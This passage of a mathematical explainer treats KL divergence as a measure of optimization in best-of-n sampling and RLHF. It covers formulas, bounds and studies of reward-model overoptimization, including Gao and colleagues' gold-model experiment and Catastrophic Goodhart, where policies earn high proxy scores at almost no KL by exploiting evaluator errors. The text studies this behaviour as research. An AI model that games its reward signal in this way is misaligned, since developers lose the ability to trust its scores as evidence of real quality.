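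A large KL therefore means that a policy has changed a great deal, but concluding that it has improved requires other evidence. OpenAI can treat KL as an amount of optimization because the change in the setting it analyzes comes from optimizing a known score. When the source of the change is unknown, some of the change may be wasted, and Scott Garrabrant has proposed a correction for that.

KL divergence doesn't rank outcomes, which is an advantage when it is used as a penalty. Beirami and colleagues say that developers want a small KL because it implies that the new policy largely keeps the base policy's capabilities. A reward model scores only part of what people value in a reply. A penalty based on the same scores would not reflect damage to the rest, whereas KL at least does.

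### From actions to outcomes

KL can be measured at different points between a decision and its consequences. Suppose someone has four keys, two of which open a certain door, and the base policy is to try one key at random. A search always picks one particular key that works. The KL divergence is 2 bits when measured on the choice of key, because a one-in-four choice has become certain, but only 1 bit when measured on the state of the door, because the door would have opened half the time anyway. The other bit comes from choosing between two keys that work equally well.

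The bits can't increase on the way from key to door. This is a case of the *data processing inequality*, which states that the KL of the outcomes is at most the KL of the actions that cause them. The proof applies the chain rule to actions and outcomes together, in both orders:

KL(actions) + KL(outcomes given actions) = KL(outcomes) + KL(actions given outcomes)

The second term on the left is zero because each action has the same outcome probabilities under both policies. The second term on the right can't be negative. So KL(outcomes) can't exceed KL(actions). For the keys, the equation is 2 + 0 = 1 + 1.

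The inequality applies at every later step too, so bits can be lost along a chain of causes but never gained. An operator with ten on-off switches, which the base policy sets at random, can change the settings by at most 10 bits. The operator therefore cannot guarantee an outcome that had less than a 1 in 1,024 chance under random settings.

The inequality doesn't limit how important the outcome is. If one setting of the switches starts a power station, the operator can start it with 10 bits, because random settings would start it one time in 1,024. The inequality also depends on the world responding only to the actions. If other people behave differently because they learn that a new policy is in charge, the outcomes can change by more bits than the operator's actions do.

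### How much KL does a good average result need?

The data processing inequality also links KL to the log-fraction measure. An output's log-fraction depends only on the output, so the distribution of log-fractions can't diverge from its base distribution by more nats than the policy diverges from the base policy. We can therefore find the least KL needed for a given average log-fraction by finding the smallest change in the distribution of log-fractions that produces this average.

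For a continuous ranking, the log-fractions of draws from the base policy follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 1 nat. Suppose a new policy has an average log-fraction of *m* nats, where *m* is at least 1. Exponential reweighting, with the log-fraction as the reward, reaches this average with the smallest KL divergence from the base policy. It multiplies the base density *e*^(−*t*) by an exponential that grows more slowly than *e*^*t*, which gives another exponential distribution with a longer tail. If its mean is *m*, its density is (1/*m*) · *e*^(−*t*/*m*).

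The log ratio of the new density to the old one is *t* − *t*/*m* − ln *m*. Under the new distribution the average of *t* is *m*, so the average log ratio is *m* − 1 − ln *m*. Every policy with an average log-fraction of *m* nats therefore satisfies

KL(new ‖ base) ≥ *m* − 1 − ln *m*

The table compares this minimum with the KL of a filter that reaches the same average by accepting only outputs above a cutoff:

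| Average log-fraction, nats | Least possible KL, nats | KL of a filter with the same average, nats |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.31 | 1 |
| 5 | 2.39 | 4 |
| 10 | 6.70 | 9 |
| 20 | 16.00 | 19 |

The minimum-KL policy has a divergence ln *m* nats lower than the filter's because it is less consistent. At an average log-fraction of 10 nats, the filter always returns an output in the top 0.012% of the base policy's outputs. The minimum-KL policy returns an output from outside the top 37% almost one time in ten, and offsets this with occasional extremely rare outputs. Most users would probably want the filter, even though both policies have the same average log-fraction.

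The bound also holds for discrete outcomes and for rankings with ties, because these can only lower the log-fractions of draws from the base policy, but it may then be far from tight. For example, always choosing the best of eight equally likely outcomes gives an average of 2.08 nats. The bound then requires a KL of at least 0.35, while the actual KL is 2.08. Mroueh uses the same exponential distribution with the data processing inequality to bound the KL of best-of-n selection.

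KL also limits the average log-fraction. A policy whose KL from its base is 1 nat can have an average log-fraction of at most about 3.1 nats. KL sets no minimum above zero, since the model that always emits one arbitrary string has a KL of 312 bits and can still have an average log-fraction close to 0.

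## How much does choosing the best of n samples add?

Best-of-*n* selection changes a policy's answers without retraining. The developer chooses *n*, so they can use simple probability to calculate the new policy's KL divergence from the original before drawing any samples.

### From ranks to a formula

An output's rank *u* is the fraction of the base policy's outputs that score lower than it, so an output with *u* = 0.9 beats 90% of them. If no two outputs tie and each has negligible probability, the ranks of outputs sampled from the base policy are spread evenly between 0 and 1, however the scores are distributed.

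The highest of *n* draws has a rank below *u* only if all *n* draws do, which happens with probability *u*^*n* when the draws are independent. Differentiating gives the density of the highest draw's rank, *n* · *u*^(*n*−1). Ranks under the base distribution have density 1 everywhere, so best-of-*n* multiplies the probability of an output at rank *u* by this same factor. With 64 samples, only the top 6.4% of outputs become more likely. An output at the 99th percentile becomes 34 times as likely, and one at the 90th percentile becomes about 12 times less likely.

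The KL is the average logarithm of this factor over the winners:

KL = ∫₀¹ *n* · *u*^(*n*−1) · ln(*n* · *u*^(*n*−1)) d*u* = ln *n* + (*n* − 1) · (average of ln *u*)

For the winner, −ln *u* exceeds *t* when *u* is below *e*^(−*t*), which has probability *e*^(−*nt*). Integrating this over all *t* from zero upwards gives 1/*n*, so the average of ln *u* is −1/*n*, and

KL = ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*

OpenAI gives this formula in its post on Goodhart's law, and Beirami and colleagues list papers that have used it since 2020.

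### Three figures for one procedure

OpenAI mentions that one might guess ln *n* instead, because best-of-*n* is roughly like taking the top 1/*n* of the distribution. A filter that accepts only outputs in the top 1/*n* does have a KL of exactly ln *n*. The average log-fraction of the winner is the harmonic number *H*ₙ = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/*n*, which is about ln *n* + 0.58 for large *n*.

| *n* | KL of best-of-*n*, nats | KL of best-of-*n*, bits | ln *n* (filter for the top 1/*n*), nats | *H*ₙ (average log-fraction), nats |
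|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.92 | 1.39 | 2.08 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 2.65 | 2.77 | 3.38 |
| 64 | 3.17 | 4.58 | 4.16 | 4.74 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 8.52 | 6.91 | 7.49 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 14.43 | 11.00 | 11.58 |

The KL is almost a nat below ln *n* because the best of *n* samples can fall outside the top 1/*n* of the base distribution. With 64 samples, this happens about 37% of the time. A filter that accepts only the top 1/64 makes every accepted output 64 times as likely, whereas best-of-64 approaches that factor only at the very top of the ranking.

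The harmonic number appears because the log-fraction of a single base draw is exponentially distributed with a mean of 1 nat, and best-of-*n* keeps the largest of *n* such values. If *n* light bulbs have independent exponential lifetimes that average one hour, the first failure comes after 1/*n* hours on average, the second after another 1/(*n* − 1) hours, and so on until the last bulb, which burns alone for an average of one more hour. The longest-lasting bulb therefore lasts *H*ₙ hours on average, the sum of these waits.

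With *n* = 1 there is no selection, and both ln *n* and the KL are zero, but *H*₁ is 1, the score of an unoptimized draw. Subtracting this baseline reduces the best-of-64 score from 4.74 to 3.74 nats, which is still 0.57 nats above the KL.

The rest of the gap comes from how much the winner's log-fraction varies from run to run. Write *q*(*t*) for the density of the new policy's log-fractions, in nats. The base density is *e*^(−*t*), so the log ratio of the two is ln *q*(*t*) + *t*, and averaging it gives

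KL = (average log-fraction) − (entropy of the log-fractions)

The entropy is the average of −ln *q*(*t*), and it measures how spread out the log-fractions are. For a single base draw, the average log-fraction and the entropy are both 1, so the KL, which is the average minus the entropy, is zero. The filter shifts the exponential distribution upwards without changing its shape, so the entropy stays at 1, the average rises to ln *n* + 1, and the KL is ln *n*. Best-of-*n* spreads the log-fractions more widely, and its entropy approaches 1.58 nats as *n* grows. Its average is about ln *n* + 0.58 for large *n*, so its KL is about ln *n* − 1.

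Comparing the average log-fraction of one system with the KL of another can create a mismatch of up to 1.58 nats, equivalent to an almost fivefold difference in *n*.

### Samples that depend on each other

The formula assumes independent samples. If 64 samples consist of eight different answers that each appear eight times, the procedure amounts to best-of-8, and its KL is 1.20 nats instead of 3.17.

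Dependence between draws can also raise the KL. Suppose two draws always include one output from the better half and one from the worse half. The winner is then a random output from the better half, which gives a KL of 1 bit, compared with 0.28 bits for the best of two independent draws. But the KL can't exceed ln *n* nats as long as each draw, taken alone, follows the base policy, because an output must appear among the *n* draws to win, and its chance of appearing is at most *n* times its base probability.

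### Outputs that come up twice

The derivation also assumes that no output is likely enough to be drawn twice. Beirami and colleagues prove that without this assumption the formula is only an upper bound, although earlier papers treated it as exact.

With eight equally likely outcomes, the best one occupies all the ranks from 7/8 to 1. The formula overestimates the KL because it counts a winner near rank 1 as a bigger change than a winner near 7/8, even though they are the same outcome. The error is small for best-of-4, where the true KL is 0.90 bits and the formula gives 0.92. For best-of-64 the formula gives 4.58 bits, but the true KL can't be more than 3 bits, the value for always getting the best outcome.

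For a fair coin, the true KL divergence stays below 1 bit (ln 2 nats) however many times the coin is tossed, but the formula gives more than 1 bit at five tosses and 8.5 bits at a thousand, and its value keeps growing.

Let *C* be the probability that two independent draws from the base policy are identical. Beirami and colleagues show that

ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n* − (true KL) ≤ 2*n*(*n* − 1) · *C*

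If *C* is the probability that two draws are identical, *n* draws contain *n*(*n* − 1) · *C*/2 identical pairs on average. The formula is too high by at most 4 nats per expected identical pair. *C* can't be larger than the probability of the most likely output, so if no output has a probability above one in a million, the error for 64 samples is at most 0.008 nats. For 1,000 samples, the bound rises to 2 nats, a third of the formula's value.

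By contrast, when the best output has a base probability of ε and *n* is much larger than 1/ε, the search finds that output almost every time, and the KL settles at ln(1/ε) while the formula's value keeps rising. The true KL can also level off and then rise again. One of Beirami and colleagues' examples has five possible outputs. The best has a probability of 1 in 10,000, and the other four are equally likely. The KL levels off at about 1.4 nats once the search reliably finds the second-best output. It starts to climb towards 9.2 nats only when *n* is near 10,000 and the best output begins to appear.

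Their proposed estimator needs the base probability ε of the output that won:

estimate = (1 − ε)^*n* · [ln *n* + (*n* − 1) · ln(1 − ε) − (*n* − 1)/*n*] + [1 − (1 − ε)^*n*] · ln([1 − (1 − ε)^*n*]/ε)

The formula treats the winner as a single block of width ε at the top of the ranking, and everything below it as continuous. The user averages the result over several runs. For the best of four coin tosses, this formula gives 0.50 nats and the usual formula gives 0.64, while the true value is 0.46.

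The estimate never exceeds the usual formula. Beirami and colleagues conjecture that its average is also never below the true KL. Tens of thousands of random numerical tests support this, but nobody has proved it. They also tried the estimate on Gemma 9B IT, a Google language model. For prompts such as "What is the capital of France?", where a few answers have most of the probability, the usual formula was already far too high at about 20 samples.

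Companies that sell access to a model often don't reveal the probabilities of its answers. Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Best-of-N Policy Evaluation for Inference-Time Alignment*, get around this by using ranks. Suppose a fraction *a* of base outputs score lower than a given output, and a fraction *b* score no higher than it. If different outputs always have different scores, best-of-*n* multiplies that output's probability by

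*b*^(*n*−1) + *b*^(*n*−2) · *a* + … + *a*^(*n*−1)

Drawing and scoring samples is enough to estimate *a* and *b*. When the output is so rare that both are close to *u*, the sum becomes *n* · *u*^(*n*−1), as in the derivation. Schweisthal and colleagues use this factor to estimate how good best-of-*n* answers are. The average of its logarithm over the winning samples is the KL divergence.

Mroueh extends the upper bound to cases with infinitely many outputs and to evaluators that give some outputs the same score. The proof requires that selection not change the relative probabilities of outputs with equal scores. Choosing at random among tied samples meets this requirement. The formula is exact if every output has its own score and the scores form a continuous range.

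Ties cap the KL just as they cap the log-fraction. If the evaluator marks answers only as right or wrong, and the base policy is right one time in ten, the limit is log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 bits.

Mroueh also bounds the KL in the reverse direction, from the base policy to the best-of-*n* policy, by *n* − 1 − ln *n*. For 64 samples that is 58.8 nats, compared with 3.17 in the usual direction. The reverse KL is so large because half of the base policy's outputs fall in the lower half of the ranking, and best-of-64 almost never returns one of those. It stays finite because best-of-*n*, unlike a filter, can still return any output the base policy can.

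### The cost of a bit

Each doubling of *n* adds a little less than 1 bit of KL. Setting ln *n* − 1 equal to *k* · ln 2 gives *n* ≈ *e* · 2^*k*, the number of samples needed for a KL of *k* bits. Ten bits take about 2,800 samples, 20 bits 2.9 million, and 40 bits 3 trillion. OpenAI reports that its reinforcement learning typically reached about 10 nats before the true objective started to fall. Best-of-*n* would need about 60,000 samples per answer to reach 10 nats.

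Fixing the number of samples in advance adds to the number needed. A filter that keeps drawing until an output scores above a threshold reaches a KL of *k* bits in 2^*k* draws on average, without the extra factor of *e*. Beirami and colleagues show that the number of draws can also be used to estimate the KL. If the first output to pass is draw number *M*, the sum 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(*M* − 1) equals the KL in nats on average, so a run that ends at the eighth draw gives an estimate of 2.6 nats.

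To compare the two procedures, Beirami and colleagues use the *win rate*, the probability that an output from the new policy scores higher than a fresh output from the base policy, with a tie counting as half a win. For best-of-*n* it is at most *n*/(*n* + 1). The *n* samples and the fresh output are all draws from the base policy, so without ties the fresh output has a 1 in *n* + 1 chance of scoring highest. Ties lower the win rate further. With a fair coin it never exceeds 75%, because half the time the fresh flip shows the better side, and best-of-*n* can then at most tie.

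With 64 samples, best-of-*n* has a win rate of 98.5% at a KL of 3.17 nats. Drawing until a sample passes a threshold, set so that this takes 64 draws on average, gives a higher win rate of 99.2%, but its KL is 4.16 nats. Lowering the threshold until the KL is also 3.17 nats reduces the win rate to 97.9%, so best-of-*n* has the higher win rate for the same KL.

Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, prove that a cleverer way of choosing among the samples can't, in general, avoid the need for exponentially many samples. Their result covers every *sample-and-evaluate* method, meaning one that can only draw samples from the base policy, score them and return one of them.

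The proof uses an evaluator that gives 1 point to a fraction 1/*M* of the base policy's outputs and 0 to the rest. The comparison is with a policy that always returns one of the good outputs, which has a KL of log₂ *M* bits. A method that draws *N* samples misses all the good outputs with probability (1 − 1/*M*)^*N*. It must then return a bad output, and its win rate is 50 percentage points below that of the comparison policy. Its average shortfall is therefore at least half of (1 − 1/*M*)^*N*. Keeping the shortfall to at most δ requires

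*N* ≥ ln(1/(2δ)) / ln(*M*/(*M* − 1))

For a shortfall of 1 percentage point, this is about 4,000 samples at *M* = 1,024 (10 bits) and 4.1 million at 20 bits. The bound holds even though the evaluator in the proof makes no mistakes, because a method can't return a good output it never drew. It doesn't cover searches that use early scores to change what they draw next.

### How close is best-of-n to the best possible policy?

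Gui and colleagues derive the policy with the highest win rate for a given KL by using the rank *u* as the reward. This policy multiplies base probabilities by a factor proportional to *e*^(*cu*), where the constant *c* determines the KL.

Best-of-*n* comes close to the highest win rate possible at the same KL divergence. Gui and colleagues find that the difference is largest for two samples, where best-of-*n* achieves 66.7% and the optimum is 67.6%. For 64 samples, it is less than a thousandth of a percentage point. Best-of-*n* multiplies the probability of a sample at quantile *u* by *n* · *u*^(*n*−1), which equals *n* · exp((*n* − 1) · ln *u*). The optimal policy's weights are exponential in *u* itself. For large *n*, nearly all winners come from near the top of the ranking, where ln *u* is almost equal to *u* − 1, so the two policies weight them in almost the same way.

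If the goal is a high average reward instead of a high win rate, how much best-of-*n* adds depends on how rewards are distributed. *Variational Best-of-N Alignment* (2024) points out that best-of-*n* is generally not the exact optimum of the usual objective, average reward minus a KL penalty, but often performs well. The factor *u*^(*n*−1) shows that, for a continuous ranking, it is exactly optimal when the reward is an increasing linear function of ln *u*.

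Best-of-n sampling is also exactly optimal for right-or-wrong rewards when ties are broken at random. Selection then changes only the overall chance of a right answer. Any other policy with the same chance may also change the relative probabilities among the right answers or among the wrong ones, so its KL is at least as large.

With other rewards, best-of-*n* increases average reward by less than the best possible policy does at the same KL. The next table compares the two gains for rewards with a standard deviation of 1 under the base policy.

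| Rewards under the base policy | *n* | Gain from best-of-*n* | Largest gain at the same KL | Share achieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 4 | 1.03 | 1.13 | 91% |
| Normal | 64 | 2.34 | 2.52 | 93% |
| Normal | 1,000 | 3.24 | 3.44 | 94% |
| Exponential | 64 | 3.74 | 4.96 | 75% |

The exponential distribution produces extreme rewards more often than the normal distribution does. Reweighting by the size of the reward can exploit these extremes, whereas best-of-*n* uses only the rank of each output. The optimal policy in the last row again returns poor outputs more often than best-of-64 does.

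Mroueh bounds the divergence between best-of-*n* and the reweighted policy when rewards are bounded. The bound has a factor that grows exponentially as the KL penalty shrinks, so it is uninformative when selection is strong. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) studies the same divergence for very long texts in which tokens can depend on earlier ones. It divides the total by the length of the text, which makes the one-nat difference between ln *n* and the KL of best-of-*n* negligible.

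### Softer selection

A developer can close the remaining gap by sometimes picking a sample other than the highest-scoring one. *Soft best-of-n* draws *n* samples and picks one at random, with probabilities proportional to exp(*r*/λ), where *r* is the sample's reward. When λ is close to zero, the highest-scoring sample is nearly always picked, as in ordinary best-of-*n*. When λ stays fixed and *n* grows, the result approaches the exponentially reweighted policy, which has the highest expected reward of any policy with the same KL divergence from the base distribution.

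*Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) proves that the KL divergence between the soft policy and this optimum shrinks in proportion to 1/*n*, and that no faster rate holds in general. By adjusting λ and *n*, a developer can use soft best-of-*n* to approximate any point on the curve of highest reward for each KL, as long as λ isn't too small.

The restriction on λ matters because the bound on this divergence depends on λ. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) uses a bound of ln(1 + *C*/*n*), where *C* depends on the rewards and on λ. As selection becomes sharper, *C* approaches 1 divided by the base probability of the highest-scoring outputs. If that probability is one in a million, the bound becomes small only when *n* is well above a million. Softening the choice thus brings a policy closer to the optimum for its KL, but strong selection still requires many samples.

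### When the evaluator makes mistakes

The gains so far are measured by the evaluator's own ranking. Sriraman and Block examine what happens when that ranking differs from the true one. They are responding to Huang and colleagues, who showed in 2025 that best-of-*n* is suboptimal for achieving a high average true reward when the evaluator's squared error is small on typical base outputs. Such an evaluator can still make large errors on a few rare outputs, and best-of-*n* tends to select those outputs as *n* grows. Huang and colleagues therefore proposed a more complicated method that penalizes large departures from the base policy.

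Sriraman and Block reach a conclusion more favourable to best-of-*n*, using different definitions. They measure success by win rate and the evaluator's error by how often it ranks a pair of base outputs in the wrong order. By these measures, best-of-*n* with a well-chosen *n* is optimal among sample-and-evaluate methods, up to a logarithmic factor.

Best-of-*n* never makes an output more than *n* times as likely as it was under the base distribution. If the evaluator misorders a fraction ε of pairs, the true win rate is therefore at most *n* · ε below the win rate by the evaluator's ranking. For example, if it misorders one pair in a thousand, best-of-64 has a true win rate of at least 92.1%, compared with 98.5% by the evaluator's ranking. For best-of-1,000, the possible loss is 100 percentage points, so the bound guarantees nothing. A larger *n* finds better outputs but also gives the evaluator's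 errors more influence. Schweisthal and colleagues observed accuracy on school maths problems peak and then fall as *n* grew.

These results use different measures of success, so they don't contradict each other. The disagreement is about which measure developers should care about. Sriraman and Block argue that reward models usually learn from comparisons between pairs of answers, so it is unclear whether a true numerical reward exists. That is a good reason to prefer win rates for judging style or helpfulness. The argument is less convincing where a rare answer could do serious harm, because a disastrous answer and a slightly worse one each count as one loss in a win rate.

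Sriraman and Block also propose a variant that remains stable when the number of samples is large. It draws *N* samples and returns a random one from the top 1/*M* of them, instead of the best. As *N* grows, this approaches the filter for the top 1/*M*, whose KL is ln *M*. More samples then locate the cutoff more precisely but don't push the policy further towards the outputs the evaluator scores highest. The loss from misordered pairs depends on *M* and no longer increases with the number of samples. The developer still has to choose *M*, and Sriraman and Block expect ordinary best-of-*n* to remain the usual choice where this stability isn't needed.

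Hsu, Lei and Chen argue in *Best-of-Tails* (2026) that selection should be stricter for some prompts than for others. They scale the evaluator's scores to between 0 and 1, and model the share of base outputs within a distance *d* of the maximum as *d*^(1/κ). With κ = 4, about 32% of outputs score above 0.99 and the average score is 0.8, so selection can add at most 0.2. With κ = 1/4, only one output in 100 million scores above 0.99 and the average is 0.2, so selection can add up to 0.8.

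In their analysis, strict selection is better when κ is small, because good outputs are rare and a cautious method would seldom pick them. When κ is large, caution is better, because strict selection gains little and increases the damage from the evaluator's errors. They call the large-κ case "heavy-tailed", meaning that many outputs lie near the maximum, though the term more commonly means that a few rewards are extremely large.

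The method estimates κ for each prompt from the scores of its samples and adjusts how strictly it selects. In tests on mathematics, multiple-choice reasoning and human preferences, it did better than methods with fixed strictness across a range of base models and evaluators.

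## Does equal KL divergence mean equal success?

A developer who keeps whichever of 1,000 samples an evaluator scores highest gets a KL divergence of 5.91 nats regardless of the evaluator's quality, as long as no two outputs tie. But a bad evaluator may pick a sample that ranks poorly by the standard people care about.

Suppose the evaluator's scores and the outputs' true values are jointly normal under the base policy, with a correlation of 0.5. The winner's score averages 3.24 standard deviations above the mean. Only 0.06% of base outputs score that high, so the winner is worth 10.7 bits by the evaluator's ranking. Its true value averages only 1.62 standard deviations above the mean. About 5% of base outputs are at least that good, so it is worth about 4.2 bits by true value.

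Suppose the score is the true value plus independent noise with three times the variance, which gives a correlation of 0.5 between score and true value. The score's standard deviation is then twice the true value's, so a score 3.24 of its own standard deviations above the mean is 6.48 of the true value's standard deviations above it. Because selection by score can't separate value from noise, the 6.48 splits in proportion to their variances, with 1.62 coming from value and 4.86 from noise.

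Other correlations give very different results for the same 5.91 nats:

| Correlation of score with true value | Winner's mean true value, standard deviations | Base outputs at least that good | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.24 | 0.06% | 10.7 |
| 0.9 | 2.92 | 0.18% | 9.1 |
| 0.5 | 1.62 | 5.3% | 4.2 |
| 0.1 | 0.32 | 37% | 1.4 |
| 0 | 0 | 50% | 1.0 |
| −0.5 | −1.62 | 95% | 0.1 |

The bits in the table are for an output exactly at the mean. Averaging the log-fraction over winners gives slightly more, about 4.7 bits at a correlation of 0.5.

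Two selection processes can also be equally successful with different KL divergences. Selecting the best of 12 samples with a perfect evaluator gives a mean true value of 1.63, the same as selecting the best of 1,000 with the flawed evaluator, but at a lower KL divergence of 1.57 nats.

In this model, the evaluator's flaws waste most of the search, but a longer search is never harmful. With 60,000 samples, the winner's mean true value would rise to about 2.1. Real evaluators often perform worse than this one.

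### The gold-model experiment

The best-known measurements are in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, which Gao, Schulman and Hilton first released in 2022. They needed far more judgments of quality than they could afford to buy from people, so they treated the scores of a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the *gold* reward model, as the true quality. In each of 100,000 pairs of replies, they labeled the one with the higher gold score as better. They trained smaller *proxy* reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these comparisons and kept the rest for testing.

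The policy was a GPT-3 model, usually with 1.2 billion parameters and sometimes with 6 billion. They optimized its replies against a proxy, either by best-of-*n* selection or by reinforcement learning, and checked the results with the gold model. To save samples, they estimated the result for every smaller *n* from one large batch, a method OpenAI also describes. For example, four samples form six pairs. The top sample is the better one in three pairs, the second in two and the third in one, so weighting their scores by 3/6, 2/6 and 1/6 gives an estimate for best-of-2.

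In both methods, the gold score first rose and then fell as the KL grew. Write *d* for the square root of the KL in nats, and measure the gold score from the base policy's average. The curves that Gao and colleagues fitted are

best-of-*n*: gold score = *d* · (α − β · *d*)

reinforcement learning: gold score = *d* · (α − β · ln *d*)

The constants α and β differ between the two methods and depend on the proxy. The best-of-*n* curve peaks at *d* = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance, which is four times the KL. The reinforcement-learning curve returns to zero at *e* times the distance of its peak, or about 7.4 times the KL. If a reinforcement-learning run peaks at 10 nats, its fitted curve returns to the base policy's level at about 74 nats. The reinforcement-learning formula can't be right for very small changes, because its slope is infinite at *d* = 0.

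The researchers chose the best-of-*n* formula after seeing data only up to *n* = 1,000, about 6 nats. They then ran the experiment up to *n* = 60,000, about 10 nats, and the formula predicted the new results well. They found no satisfactory formula for the proxy scores.

The joint normal model explains only part of these curves. If scores are normally distributed, the largest gain for a given KL is proportional to *d*, so both score and true value would rise linearly with *d*. Gao and colleagues accordingly attribute the gap between the initial slopes of the proxy and gold curves to noise. They attribute most of the later fall, the β term, to replies unlike any in the proxy's training data. For instance, if longer answers were always better in that data, the proxy may keep rewarding length after it has stopped helping.

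Larger proxies had a smaller β, so they produced a higher gold score at the same KL. More training data also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. The larger policy started out better and gained less than the smaller one, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL.

These results measure success by a reward model's scores. The experiment doesn't account for any difference between the gold model's scores and what people want. The gold and proxy models also belong to the same family, so they may share mistakes that people wouldn't make.

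### Comparing best-of-n with reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-*n* to reach the same gold score, and its gold score began to fall at a higher KL. The methods differ because best-of-*n* always draws from the original policy, so its KL grows only with the logarithm of *n*. In reinforcement learning, each step starts from the policy that the previous step produced, and without a KL penalty the divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps.

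Gao and colleagues conclude that KL shouldn't be used to compare the amount of optimization between different methods. Some changes raise the KL without raising either score, like the faulty model's arbitrary string. Other small, well-targeted changes alter behaviour a great deal while adding very little KL. They still found KL useful within a single method, because it gave smooth curves and consistent peaks.

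OpenAI makes the same point, writing that "not all nats are equal". For small amounts of KL, best-of-*n* improves the objective more per nat than reinforcement learning does. At larger amounts, best-of-*n* needs so many samples that reinforcement learning takes less compute, despite using more nats.

The proxy score was a better common scale. When Gao and colleagues plotted gold score against proxy score, the two methods looked much more alike, though not identical. Reinforcement learning at first needed a higher proxy score to reach a given gold score, but it later peaked at a higher gold score than best-of-*n* did.

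A KL penalty raised the proxy score at a given KL but did not measurably improve the gold score, so its effect resembled stopping training early. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives a more favourable account, in which a higher penalty reduces overoptimization at a given KL but may require more training steps. The two accounts may be compatible, since Gao and colleagues warn that their result could be particularly sensitive to the training settings.

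Many policies can solve a new task equally well, and their KL from the original model can be small or large depending on the training method. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate given answers. Reinforcement learning tended towards the policies closest in KL to the original model, while supervised fine-tuning could end up arbitrarily far away.

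### High scores at almost no KL

In the experiments so far, policies with a small KL at least avoided serious failures. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that if the evaluator's errors are *heavy-tailed*, this protection can fail completely, because some policies earn an arbitrarily high average score at a KL close to zero with no gain in true value. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

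A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding *t* shrinks more slowly than any exponential *e*^(−*at*), however small the positive constant *a*. Financial returns are a familiar example. Normal and exponential distributions are light-tailed.

The proof constructs a policy that nearly always behaves like the base policy but occasionally returns an output with an enormous score. Suppose its score exceeds a threshold *t* with a small probability *s*, while the base policy's score does so with a far smaller probability *F*(*t*). The average score rises by roughly *s* · *t*, and the KL is roughly *s* · ln(*s*/*F*(*t*)). The KL needed for a given rise in average score therefore depends on how quickly ln(1/*F*(*t*)) grows compared with *t*. It grows with the square of *t* under a normal distribution and in proportion to *t* under an exponential one. Under a heavy-tailed distribution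 it grows more slowly than *t*, so a higher threshold achieves the same average score with less KL.

The next table shows the KL of such a policy when *s* is just large enough to raise the average score by about 10. The heavy-tailed scores exceed *t* with probability 1/*t*³. The standard deviation is 1 for the exponential and normal scores and about 0.9 for the heavy-tailed scores.

| Threshold *t* | KL with heavy-tailed scores, nats | KL with exponential scores, nats | KL with normal scores, nats |
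|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.68 | 9.7 | 500 |
| 1,000 | 0.10 | 9.9 | 5,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 10.0 | 50,000 |

With light tails, any policy that raises the average score by 10 must have a KL divergence of at least 7.6 nats for the exponential scores and 50 nats for the normal ones. With the heavy tail, a policy that scores above 10,000 once in 1,500 answers achieves the same increase with a divergence of about a hundredth of a nat.

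If those enormous scores are errors unrelated to quality, the answers that earn them are no better than average, so the policy's average true value doesn't change. Kwa and colleagues also prove that when true values are light-tailed, a KL near zero can change their average only slightly, whether or not the scores reflect quality.

They prove a more encouraging result for light-tailed errors that are independent of true value. If true value has no upper limit, the policy with the best trade-off between score and KL reaches any level of true value once the KL penalty is weak enough. The joint normal model is an example. In that model, a very high score most likely combines a fairly high value with a fairly large error, because an extreme amount of either alone would be much rarer. With heavy-tailed errors, a very high score nearly always comes from one huge error.

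Whether the evaluator's error is independent of the true value matters as much as the tails. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which true value has a standard deviation of 1, and the error has a standard deviation of 2 when the true value lies between −1 and 1 and is zero otherwise. Under strong selection, this evaluator does worse than one that errs everywhere, despite being error-free outside that range. A score above 10 could come from a true value above 10, which is a 10-standard-deviation event, or from a mediocre output with an error of about 5 standard deviations, which is far more common. They say the average true value approaches 0 as the cutoff rises. The limit appears to be 1, since outputs near the upper edge of the range need slightly smaller errors. In either case, the average true value stops improving, whereas it would grow without limit if errors were the same size everywhere.

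To find out which kind of tail real evaluators have, they examined two open reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and one based on Pythia 1.4B. Starling's scores for 16,000 texts written by Llama 7B-chat looked roughly normal, as did the Pythia model's scores for random token strings. Starling's scores for random strings were ambiguous.

Random samples reveal little about extremely rare texts, so the researchers also used a search program that alters a text token by token to raise its score. The best text it found scored 2.24, while the chat model's outputs averaged 0.33. The chat model gave that text a log probability of about −1,340 nats. A policy that returned it 1% of the time and otherwise matched the chat model would have a KL of 13.35 nats and gain only about 0.02 in average score. A filter that accepted only the top 1 in 630,000 outputs would have the same KL and gain far more. However,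 the search covered a tiny fraction of the possible texts, so it can't rule out a heavy tail.

Light-tailed errors that are independent of true value shouldn't cause the fall in the gold-model experiment. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that errors and true value depend on each other, so that the features which earn undeserved scores also make replies worse. They can't rule out that OpenAI's reward models had heavy-tailed errors instead. The first explanation matches the fitted curves better, because both curves eventually drop below the base policy's level, and selecting for high scores can't lower the average true value if errors are independent of true value.

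The *chi-squared divergence* can detect the occasional enormous score. It averages the probability ratio minus 1, whereas KL averages the ratio's logarithm. Hsu and colleagues describe a proposal by Huang and colleagues to penalize it. For the heavy-tailed policies in the table, the chi-squared divergence rises from about 4,000 to 400,000 as the KL falls from 0.68 to 0.01, so the penalty would rule those policies out. The penalty would also be large for useful selection, since a filter that accepts one output in a thousand has a chi-squared divergence of 999.

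### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

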